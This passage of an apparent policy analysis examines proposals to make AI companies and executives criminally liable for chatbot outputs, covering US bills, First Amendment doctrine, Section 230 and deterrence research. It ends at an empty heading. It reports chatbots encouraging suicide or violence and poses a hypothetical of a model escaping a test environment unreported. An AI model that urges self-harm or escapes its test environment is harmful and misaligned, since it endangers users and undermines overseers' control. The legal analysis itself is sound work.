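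The bill's civil rules might well matter more than its crimes. Companies would have to verify users' ages and keep minors away from "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship. In Hawley's draft of the new text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), each breach of these rules carries a penalty of up to $250,000, the same maximum as for the crimes, and the government doesn't have to prove that the company acted knowingly. Stricter state laws would remain in force. EFF, a digital-rights group, had criticised the original bill for imposing age checks on nearly every public chatbot, and the committee limited the checks to companions. Civil liberties groups have also criticised the bill's language as overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting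 with AI*.

The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill, so it may well lapse in January.

### Florida's unwritten crime

James Uthmeier announced his proposal in Tampa on 8 September. Nobody had drafted the legislation by then, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), and no text seems to have appeared since. Uthmeier has described the defendants and penalties in much more detail than the crime.

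A company could be liable without having an office in Florida. Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the proposal would cover anyone with practical control over a system available in the state, including social media platforms that use chatbots. Uthmeier's office has also mentioned companies that only distribute an AI product. Apple, for example, distributes ChatGPT through its app store but can't change the chatbot's answers. It could be charged if distribution alone is enough, but probably not if every defendant must have practical control.

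The crime would apply to companies whose products "aid or abet" criminal activity, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*. Under Florida law, aiding or abetting already requires a conscious intent that somebody commit the crime. If the bill kept that requirement, it would give prosecutors little power they don't already have. Dropping intent altogether could make OpenAI criminally liable each time a fraudster used ChatGPT to polish an email, and FOX 35 says that Uthmeier does want to hold companies accountable when scammers use their products. If the bill didn't mention a mental state, courts would probably still require some guilty knowledge, as they usually do for serious crimes.

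A version in between seems more workable. For example, a company could be guilty if it knew that its chatbot regularly helped users plan violence and didn't take reasonable steps to stop it. This standard would be close to recklessness, and the main evidence would be the company's test results and internal warnings.

Uthmeier has also complained that OpenAI should have alerted the police about the gunman's questions. That is an argument for a different crime, failing to report a threat. Florida already punishes people who knowingly fail to report child abuse. A reporting crime would be easier to write, because the legislature could specify what kind of threat counts, who must have seen it and how quickly they must report it. But companies afraid of prosecution would probably report many harmless people, such as novelists researching a crime.

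Suspension is the most severe of the penalties. OpenAI would have to block everybody in Florida, and businesses there would lose any other software that runs on its models. A more likely outcome is a court-ordered monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company has fixed the problem. Uthmeier acknowledged that a company can't go to prison, but he has not said whether the crime he proposes would apply to executives personally. He plans to seek the legislation in the regular session that begins in March, unless the governor calls a special session sooner.

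### How Tennessee's felonies disappeared

Tennessee considered the crime with the harshest penalty. SB 1493, which State Senator Becky Massey introduced in December 2025, would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage or support suicide or criminal homicide. Class A felonies, which include second-degree murder, carry 15 to 60 years in prison. Individuals, companies and nonprofits could all have been charged, according to LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026). So could the developer of a base model, if it knew that somebody would use the model to train the prohibited system. The crime would have been complete when the training ended, even if nobody ever used the system.

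Hardly any company deliberately trains a model to encourage suicide, so that clause might rarely have applied. But the bill also forbade training AI to provide emotional support in open-ended conversations or to simulate a human being, and companies do both deliberately. An engineer who trained a chatbot to comfort widowers would have faced the same sentence as a murderer. National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot.

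The governor signed SB 1493 on 22 May 2026. By then the bill only required a state advisory commission to study AI and report by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026). The felony in the earlier version did not become law in Tennessee, although LegiList still includes it in its summary of the bill and lists the bill as "enacted". Legislators also substituted a study for another bill, on companion chatbots that could encourage minors to harm themselves, according to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026).

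A less famous bill contained the best-drafted output crime of the group. As LegiList's *SB 1815* (2026) describes it, the owner of an AI system would have committed a felony only if:

- a user had told the system of an intent to commit suicide;
- the system then encouraged the user to do it, or to attempt it, within an imminent period;
- the owner knew, or reasonably should have known, that the system could do this;
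- the owner had negligently let that user have access to it.

After several widely reported deaths, any chatbot company should know that its product could fail in this way. Most cases would therefore have depended on whether the company was negligent, meaning that its safeguards were unreasonable. Juries already decide this in civil suits, but deciding it in a criminal trial would put people at risk of prison for carelessness.

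The state Senate removed the AI clause in March, so the law the governor signed does not apply to companies whose chatbots encourage suicide. Under the law, a person who intentionally urges someone they know to be suicidal to kill themselves faces up to 12 years in prison, according to 3B Media News' *Coercive Suicide Prevention Bill Signed Into Law by Governor Lee* (2026).

### What states have passed instead

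No state appears to have made AI companies criminally liable for what their models say. The closest law is probably the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, which forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, harm to others or criminal activity. Because it requires intent, the law is about as hard to use against an ordinary chatbot company as a murder statute. The penalties are civil, at up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix. A company that finds a violation through its own adversarial testing has a defence.

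Several other states took up chatbot safety bills in 2026, largely modelled on a 2025 California law. NPR found that the technology industry played a large part in drafting many of them, and that some of the new laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. Florida created a new AI crime in March, but it punishes people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material, The Capitolist reports.

Legislators have been fairly willing to make AI companies pay and to imprison people who misuse AI, but so far they have not made the companies subject to prosecution.

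### Convicting the person in charge

Under federal food and drug law, shipping a contaminated, mislabelled or unapproved product is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, and the government doesn't have to prove intent. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the government can charge anyone whose position gave them the power to prevent or correct the violation and who failed to do so. The Supreme Court established this doctrine in two cases, and a third case tested whether someone convicted under it could be imprisoned.

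Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a small company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below strength, but Dotterweich had no personal part in the shipments. The jury convicted him but couldn't agree about the company. His sentence was a $500 fine on each of three counts and 60 days' probation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four, reasoning that Congress had put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

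John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when the FDA wrote to him about rats in a Baltimore warehouse. It had written to him earlier about similar conditions in Philadelphia. When Park asked, his staff told him that the manager in Baltimore was dealing with the problem, but inspectors returned and still found signs of rodents. The trial court fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975), while allowing a defence for an executive who was "powerless" to prevent the violation. That defence didn't cover Park, because the trouble in Philadelphia had already shown him that he couldn't rely on his subordinates.

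Jack DeCoster owned the Iowa egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty, and the government accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They argued that the Constitution forbids imprisonment for such a crime, and lost by two votes to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). The trial judge had based the sentences on more than their titles, finding that they had known about salmonella in their barns and had done too little about it, at a company whose employees had bribed a federal inspector.

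### What this would mean for a laboratory's chief executive

A chief executive would almost certainly know that the company is releasing its best model, so the doctrine would add little if the company openly defied the law. It would matter for violations that the chief executive might not hear about. Suppose an approval law requires developers to report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of a test environment. An engineer notices an escape, decides that it was harmless, and tells only a manager, so the company doesn't report it and the chief executive never learns of it. The chief executive would be innocent if the crime required knowledge or recklessness, but under *Park* a jury could convict, because a chief executive has the power to set up a system for getting escapes reported.

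That seems a reasonable use of the doctrine, because the duty is clear and compliance depends on things the person in charge controls, such as staffing and who reports to whom.

Applying it to outputs would be much harder to justify. Even a very reliable chatbot can fail several times a day if enough people use it. If every failure were an offence, the chief executive of what might be the safest chatbot on the market would be committing crimes daily. The "powerless" defence might not help, because prosecutors could answer that the executive was free not to sell the chatbot. Courts have applied the defence strictly before. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), the president of a Hawaiian food company could not keep birds out of a warehouse and was waiting to finish a wire cage. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the company could have built the cage sooner.

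Drug executives don't face this problem, because the law doesn't treat each side effect of a properly approved and labelled drug as a crime. They are liable for breaking rules about approval, manufacturing and labelling. A faithful copy of the FDA's regime would therefore make AI executives criminally liable for breaking similar rules, but it would not support convicting them whenever a model says something terrible.

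The penalties would also have to stay fairly low. Courts are more willing to waive proof of knowledge when the punishment is light, and in *Staples v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court required it for a firearms felony that carried up to ten years. The Sanders–Casar bill's 20-year maximum is easier to defend because it requires proof of recklessness. The drug law raises its maximum to three years for a second conviction, still without proof of intent.

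A conviction can harm an executive more than the sentence does. Three executives of Purdue Frederick, the company behind the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers in 2007 and got probation. The government then barred them from federal health programmes for years, which all but ended their careers in the industry.

### The Declaration's narrower demand

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems or ones causing catastrophic harm", but not for lesser violations. Hardin's (2026) press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes the demand as covering certain egregious harms.

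The part about children would punish breaking a rule, so a legislature would first have to prohibit some kind of system, as the GUARD Act would by keeping AI companions away from minors. Under the part about catastrophes, liability would depend on the resulting harm. If legislators borrowed the FRONTIER Act's high threshold for a catastrophe, executives whose company's chatbot helped one gunman kill two people would not face charges under this part.

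The signatories didn't say what mental state a conviction would require, and "responsible" could mean either the executive who approved the system or whoever was in charge at the time. On the second reading, the proposal would cover less than the drug law but could be much harsher, because people would expect far more than a $250 fine after a catastrophe. A legislature that wanted long sentences would probably have to require at least recklessness. The Declaration's website reports that 72% of likely voters believe AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, but civil suits against companies could satisfy those voters, so the finding is poor evidence of support for jailing anybody.

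### Is it fair to punish somebody who didn't know?

One argument for charging executives without proof of knowledge is that they can learn about dangers the public can't. In *Dotterweich*, the Court reasoned that a drug company's managers at least have the opportunity to inform themselves, while the public is "wholly helpless". A parent can't inspect a language model any more than a patient can test a pill. Requiring proof of knowledge also rewards executives who avoid hearing bad news, and employees who want to please them will often keep it from them. Fining the company doesn't fully solve this, since the shareholders pay and the executive may have left.

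Justice Frank Murphy objected in his *Dotterweich* dissent that guilt is personal, and that a conviction stigmatises someone who may have done nothing blameworthy. One reply is that the doctrine does punish a fault, which is failing to use the power that comes with the job. Judge Raymond Gruender, whose vote decided *DeCoster*, read it this way and thought the DeCosters had been negligent. Executives also choose their jobs and are paid very well to accept the responsibility. This is a decent answer for food, where everyone knows that rats don't belong in a warehouse. It is weaker for chatbots, because experts still disagree about what a careful company would do, and an executive can't be negligent in any clear sense without a standard to fall short of. An approval agency could set that standard by writing specific rules.

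Defenders also point out that prosecutors rarely bring these cases against people who had no warning. Under FDA guidance, officials should consider factors including how serious and obvious a violation was. But this discretion protects executives only as far as they can trust the prosecutor. In 2026 the Trump administration was in open conflict with Anthropic, and a crime that any chief executive might commit unknowingly would have given it useful leverage.

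To stop executives from pleading ignorance after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 requiring the chief executives of public companies to certify financial reports personally. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison. An AI law could likewise require chief executives to certify that their companies had run the required tests and reported every incident. An executive whose staff had lied would remain innocent, but one who had received the bad results and signed anyway would find it hard to claim ignorance.

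## Do free speech law and Section 230 limit these proposals?

An output crime punishes a company for words, and the First Amendment lets American governments punish words only in a few situations. Most of those require that somebody wanted a crime to happen, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against OpenAI anyway. Free speech law probably leaves more room for an approval agency, provided the agency judges what a model can do rather than which opinions it expresses. Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply, matters less for chatbots than for social media because a chatbot composes its own answers.

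### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), federal judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the company had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why they were comparable.

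The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling (Dobson Santiago, *The Listener's First Amendment*, 2026). In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), the think tank TechFreedom accused Conway of defying law and logic. Her ruling was narrower than this criticism suggests, because she left the question open for later in the case.

If chatbot output is speech, it could be the developer's or the user's. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue for both in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They compare a developer that picks training data and corrects a model's answers to a publisher that hires reporters and sets an editorial line. They admit that this comparison is harder to defend for answers nobody at the company predicted, and they put more weight on the user, who has a right to read and often uses the model to write.

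A reader's right to receive speech doesn't depend on the writer having free speech rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the First Amendment rights of the people it was addressed to, although the foreign governments that sent it had doubtful claims of their own.

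Other scholars say the output is nobody's speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that no person communicates anything when a model produces text. He would treat the output like loudspeakers or the act of listening, which governments can regulate more easily than speech. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy say that speakers must know what they are saying as they say it, and no developer knows what a chatbot will say in this way. Columbia Journalism Review reports that their test would exclude everything produced by models trained with gradient descent, the standard method. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) takes a middle position and would protect AI content to the extent that it bears on democratic self-government. That would cover an answer about tax policy but perhaps not instructions for making a bomb.

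In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) objects that if only human writing is protected, someone has to distinguish it from machine writing, and no existing tool does that reliably. Platforms might end up demanding identification from everyone who posts.

The reader's claim seems the strongest of these. If chatbot output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots from criticising its governor, and voters who wanted to ask about the governor would lose the most.

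### What courts have done since *Garcia*

Courts have mostly avoided the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same month as *Garcia*, ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host. A Georgia judge applied ordinary libel law, including the protection it gives publishers sued by public figures, and OpenAI won. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to suspend the account of a man accused of stalking his former girlfriend. OpenAI objected on First Amendment grounds, but the judge didn't address that objection, according to The Gold Report's *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech*.

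Civil plaintiffs try to avoid free speech law by suing over a product's design, which has worked against social media companies. On 9 June 2026, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because the jury had evidence that design features harmed the plaintiff regardless of what content she saw (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Eight state attorneys general took a similar approach on 14 October, each suing OpenAI over how it designed and marketed ChatGPT (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

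The distinction is much harder to draw for a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design fault. But if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages, the messages themselves are the fault, as Dobson Santiago points out. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product and says it isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November, the company asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

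Arguing that the problem is a chatbot's design would help prosecutors less, because the GUARD Act defines its crimes by what the chatbot does in conversation, such as soliciting minors to commit suicide. A court would find it hard to treat those provisions as rules about design.

### A chatbot that urges a crime

Even if a model's output is speech, the government can punish some of it. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists incitement, true threats and obscenity among the unprotected kinds of speech.

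The modern test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). An Ohio court had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, over a filmed rally at which he talked of taking revenge on the government. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court threw out the conviction of an anti-war protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because "later" was too vague to count as imminent.

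Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is thinking of shooting his manager at next week's meeting, and it replies that the manager deserves it and he should go ahead. He has a week to reconsider, and someone else has time to stop him, so the crime probably isn't imminent. If he gets the same reply while sitting in the office car park with a loaded gun, about to act, the crime is imminent and the reply may well make it more likely.

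Intent would still be missing, because nobody at the company knew about the conversation and the model can't be the defendant. A developer could lose this defence only if somebody there wanted such replies, as would be the case if an extremist group trained its own chatbot to urge attacks.

*Brandenburg* is a poor fit for speech encouraging suicide, because suicide isn't a crime in most states and so isn't "lawless action". William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court struck down the parts of its suicide law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it. By contrast, Massachusetts's highest court in 2019 upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had told her boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide.

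Different courts would therefore treat a law against chatbots encouraging suicide differently. If no exception applied, the law would have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing children's deaths is a compelling interest. The second requirement is harder to meet and depends on the law's wording. The committee's version of the GUARD Act uses "solicits, induces, or coerces", which is easier to defend than the original bill's "encourages" and "promotes", which might have covered a chatbot sympathetically discussing a novel that involves suicide.

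The GUARD Act's other crime, which concerns sexual conduct with minors, has firmer legal support. The Supreme Court has long let states keep material that is obscene for minors away from them, even when adults may have it. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court refused to extend this rule to violent video games. A California law that takes effect in July 2027 will probably test the limits. One provision requires companies to stop their companion chatbots from giving minors "excessive praise or flattery", a phrase that FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* criticises as hopelessly vague.

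### Instructions and solicitation

ChatGPT allegedly helped the Florida gunman by giving him information rather than encouragement, and courts may apply a different rule to information. The leading case is about *Hit Man*, a murder manual published by Paladin Press. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, on behalf of Horn's former husband. The victims' families sued Paladin.

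In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment didn't bar a suit against the publisher of a book that gave detailed instructions for murder. The court considered the book closer to helping a criminal than to advocating crime in the abstract. It therefore didn't require the crime to be imminent, and the suit could proceed even though the killer had ordered the book about a year before the murders.

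But to get a quick ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin agreed to let the court assume that the company had intended to help murderers and had known they would use the book. The court warned that merely foreseeing misuse, or knowing it was possible, might not be enough for liability in other cases, since chemistry teachers and crime novelists can foresee misuse too. OpenAI has made no similar concession. From what is public, the Florida answers also look much less like a manual than *Hit Man* did.

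Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, says it is unresolved whether the Constitution protects accurate information that helps criminals. He thinks courts might allow liability for publishers who distribute it knowingly, but are unlikely to allow liability for negligence. So a company might be liable if it learned that its chatbot kept producing a particular working bomb recipe and did nothing about it.

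*United States v. Hansen* (2023) also lets the government punish speech without proving imminence, if it proves intent. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from immigrants by falsely promising that they could become citizens through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally, and he objected that those words would cover a grandmother who tells her undocumented grandson that she hopes he stays. The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, but only by reading "encourages or induces" narrowly, as old legal terms for soliciting or helping with a crime, which require that the speaker intend the illegal act.

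A court could read the GUARD Act's "solicits" and "induces" the same way. But the bill requires only knowledge or recklessness about the chatbot's behaviour, so a judge would have to decide whether Congress may make a company criminally liable for solicitation that nobody intended. Supporters could answer that the crime is offering children a dangerous product, not soliciting anyone, but the danger still lies in the chatbot's words. *Hansen* also left open whether the government may punish speech that solicits something other than a crime, such as suicide.

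### Is recklessness enough?

Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which frightened her badly. Colorado convicted him without proving that he realised how she would take them. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state had to show he was at least reckless about whether she would take his words as threats of violence.

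The Court said the Constitution requires more than recklessness for incitement, because calls to break the law can be very close to ordinary political argument. A legislature that wants to punish chatbot companies for recklessness therefore has a good precedent when chatbots threaten people, but a weak one when they urge people to commit crimes. The Carter case offers some further support, since Massachusetts requires only wanton or reckless conduct for manslaughter. But Carter wrote her own messages, to one person she knew was suicidal.

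*Counterman* also makes Florida's manslaughter theory harder to use. Florida allows a conviction if the defendant reasonably should have known the danger, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar standard for threats. Prosecutors would be safer proving that particular managers actually knew. Tennessee's original AI clause, which required only negligence, would have been even more vulnerable to this objection. Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for careless mistakes even in civil suits. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two mushroom hunters who relied on an encyclopedia, needed liver transplants, and sued the publisher unsuccessfully.

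The suit behind the San Francisco order alleges facts that could show recklessness. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A human reviewer restored it the next day, although the chats had titles such as "Violence list expansion" and named people he was stalking. In November, his former girlfriend warned OpenAI. If this is true, someone at the company had seen the danger in a specific case.

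### Is premarket approval censorship?

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because a censor can suppress speech that no jury would have punished.

Maryland used to require cinemas to get every film approved. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set conditions for film licensing. The censor must prove that a film is unprotected, decide quickly, and go to court to block it. The court must then rule promptly.

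FDA approval would fail this test almost completely, because its reviews are slow and the applicant bears the burden of proof. That could be a constitutional problem for a product whose output is text, though it isn't one for drugs.

The closest case involving software is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government classed encryption as a weapon and required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled by two votes to one that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It found that officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants had no proper access to a court. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing,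 so the ruling is not binding precedent. Still, Anthropic could have made similar complaints about the export controls of June 2026.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the code that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Nobody reads weights or debates them one by one. They resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which Mark and Scher take *Bernstein* to have left unprotected, although the panel expressly declined to decide that point. Even if the weights are unprotected, users may have a right to read a model's answers. If they do, an order that keeps the model off the market blocks every answer it would have given, much as seizing a printing press blocks everything it would have printed.

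### The reply that the law regulates function

The best defence of requiring approval is that it regulates what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The order targeted the unlocking and would have applied whatever ideas the code conveyed. Courts call such rules content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose. They apply strict scrutiny to rules based on content.

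An approval agency would probably face both standards, depending on why it turned a model down.

| Reason for refusing approval | What the refusal targets | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into computer networks by itself | Function | Good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny |
| The model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon | Information, with an extreme danger | Strict scrutiny, which the government could pass |
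| The chatbot encourages suicidal users | Message | Strict scrutiny, with an uncertain result |
| The chatbot favours one political party | Opinion | Almost certainly unconstitutional |

For the second row, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution. The government didn't have to show that the organisations were about to attack the United States. An agency that refused to approve a model over weapons instructions would have a similar security interest, and the link to the danger would be more obvious.

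In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, because there was no longer a secret to protect. An agency would have the same difficulty if it tried to block a model after someone had posted its weights.

Critics can also object that retraining a model to pass a weapons test may make it refuse harmless questions about biology, so a rule aimed at a narrow danger could suppress a lot of ordinary speech. A court would then ask whether the agency had considered narrower fixes, such as a filter on a few topics.

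Procedure may matter as much as the reasons. Mark and Scher say an approval scheme should have clear standards, quick decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. But they also describe developers having to demonstrate safety before release, which doesn't fit easily with putting the burden on the government. The conflict disappears if a court treats the scheme as content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large park events didn't have to meet the *Freedman* conditions because officials weren't judging what anyone would say.

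The FRONTIER Act looks most likely to survive these tests because the government would have to justify stopping a model, although the lack of court review for the first order is a weakness. The Sanders–Casar bill is much more vulnerable because it would put the burden on developers and leave the standards to a department. The bill would have a better chance in court if Congress wrote the dangers into the statute and set a deadline for decisions.

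### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a man posts a death threat on Facebook, the victim can sue him but generally can't sue Meta for publishing it. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

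That definition seems to include OpenAI when ChatGPT answers a question, even if, as OpenAI could argue, its model only recombines other people's words from the training data. Human writers also learned their words from others, and Volokh notes that somebody who assembles a libel from words found on different web pages is still its author. The case is less clear when a chatbot quotes a web page verbatim, and the statute might protect the company for the quotation but not for the advice around it.

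No court has decided the question, according to Branum, and the two politicians who wrote Section 230 have said it shouldn't cover chatbots.

The answer matters more to a state prosecutor than to a federal one. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal statutes, an exception Congress wrote to keep the new protection from interfering with federal laws on obscenity and child exploitation. Section 230 therefore wouldn't block criminal prosecutions under the GUARD Act, however courts classify chatbot output. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but it preempts, or displaces, any inconsistent state law, including criminal law.

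In 2016 California charged the chief executive and two owners of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, with pimping over advertisements that users had posted. A state judge dismissed the charges that December because of Section 230. Federal prosecutors, whom Section 230 does not restrict, brought their own case in 2018, and the chief executive pleaded guilty. Congress amended Section 230 that year to let states prosecute some sex-trafficking cases, but added no exception for violence or suicide.

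Section 230 therefore probably wouldn't stop Florida from prosecuting OpenAI over ChatGPT's own answers. But it could block much of the rest of James Uthmeier's plan, which would also cover companies that only distribute an AI product. Apple could argue that OpenAI supplied the answers ChatGPT gave to a user who downloaded it from the app store. A social media platform could make the same argument about a user's AI-written post, but not about its own chatbot. A deployer that builds a homework helper on another company's model has a weaker argument, because its instructions to the model help shape each answer.

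On 24 July 2026 a federal appeals court in New Orleans blocked a Texas requirement that social media platforms monitor and filter posts promoting self-harm and other dangers. The court ruled that Section 230 preempted the requirement, according to CNA's *US appeals court blocks part of Texas children's online safety law*. One of the three judges disagreed, saying that Texas was regulating how platforms select posts and that this selection is the platforms' own speech. The ruling concerned posts by users and doesn't bind courts in Florida, which is in a neighbouring circuit, but a Florida law that made platforms filter AI-generated posts would face the same objection under Section 230.

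### Proposals to repeal it

In December 2025, senators led by Lindsey Graham introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the whole section two years after becoming law. The bill will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it. Chatbot developers probably don't have a Section 230 defence, so repeal would mainly affect platforms, app stores and others that carry somebody else's words. They might respond by deleting anything that looked risky, whether a person or a model wrote it.

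A narrower bill would suit Florida better. In 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed denying Section 230 protection in cases involving generative AI, including state criminal charges. Hawley tried to pass the bill without a vote that December, but Ted Cruz objected. A new version would settle whether Section 230 covers chatbots, but companies could still raise a First Amendment defense, which Congress can't remove by statute.

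## Would criminal liability for outputs make models safer?

Even if the courts upheld a law that punished companies for what their chatbots say, it would do little good unless companies changed how they built and ran the chatbots. Some probably would, mostly by taking warnings more seriously. But a badly written law could lead companies to make their chatbots refuse more lawful questions and to stop studying their own failures.

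### The case for prosecution

A company can treat a fine as a business cost. Suppose a safety fix would cost $50 million, and skipping it carries a one-in-ten chance of conviction and a $250 million fine. The expected fine is $25 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip the fix. A large enough fine would change that decision. In April 2026 Purdue Pharma was given more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties over opioids, according to The Straits Times' *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*, though few expected the bankrupt company to pay most of it.

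Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so even a small chance of one might outweigh the bonus for launching on time. This is the best argument for using criminal law, but it gives little support to the main proposals for output crimes. The GUARD Act's crimes carry no prison term, and James Uthmeier hasn't said whether his proposal would apply to executives.

Prosecutors can also demand internal records before they charge anyone, whereas a bereaved family must sue first and may have to defeat a motion to dismiss. The outcome of a case like Florida's would probably depend on those records. But Congress could give a regulator the same power to demand records without creating criminal liability for outputs.

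Finally, a conviction is a public finding that the company did wrong, which some families care about more than money. Character.AI settled with Megan Garcia over her son's suicide, so no court decided whether the company was to blame. But prosecutors also often settle with large companies, so a criminal case may not end in a conviction either.

### Does prosecuting companies deter them?

Researchers have found it hard to show that criminal liability deters corporate crime. *What works?* (2016) pooled 58 studies of ways to deter such crime. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect. Punishment may still have a modest effect that the studies were too weak to detect. In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (2020), Schell‐Busey, Rorie and Simpson wrote that researchers knew relatively little about whether prosecution works better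 than civil suits or regulation.

The threat of punishment may not deter companies much because they are rarely punished. Two scholars quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Vast Majority of Corporate Crimes Not Prosecuted and Not Punished* call corporate prosecutions and convictions "rare events". If the chance of conviction in the example above were one in a hundred, the expected fine would be only $2.5 million.

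How a case ends may also matter. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, studied public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. Some pleaded guilty, while others avoided conviction by agreeing to reforms, often under an outside monitor. The companies that agreed to reforms became less likely to be prosecuted again but more likely to break regulations. Shirley found no similar drop in repeat prosecutions among those that pleaded guilty, and cites other research in which violations fell while a monitor was in place and rose afterwards. Prosecutors choose which companies get which deal, so differences between the companies may explain some of these results. Still, the results give more support to the monitoring in Uthmeier's plan than to the fines.

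Shirley also cites a study of companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, which found that no conviction put a company out of business. So a conviction probably wouldn't destroy OpenAI, which makes prosecution safer to use but also a weaker deterrent.

None of this research is about AI. Chatbot companies may be easier to deter than most, because there are few of them and a death linked to a chatbot usually makes the news.

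### How chatbots behave in tests

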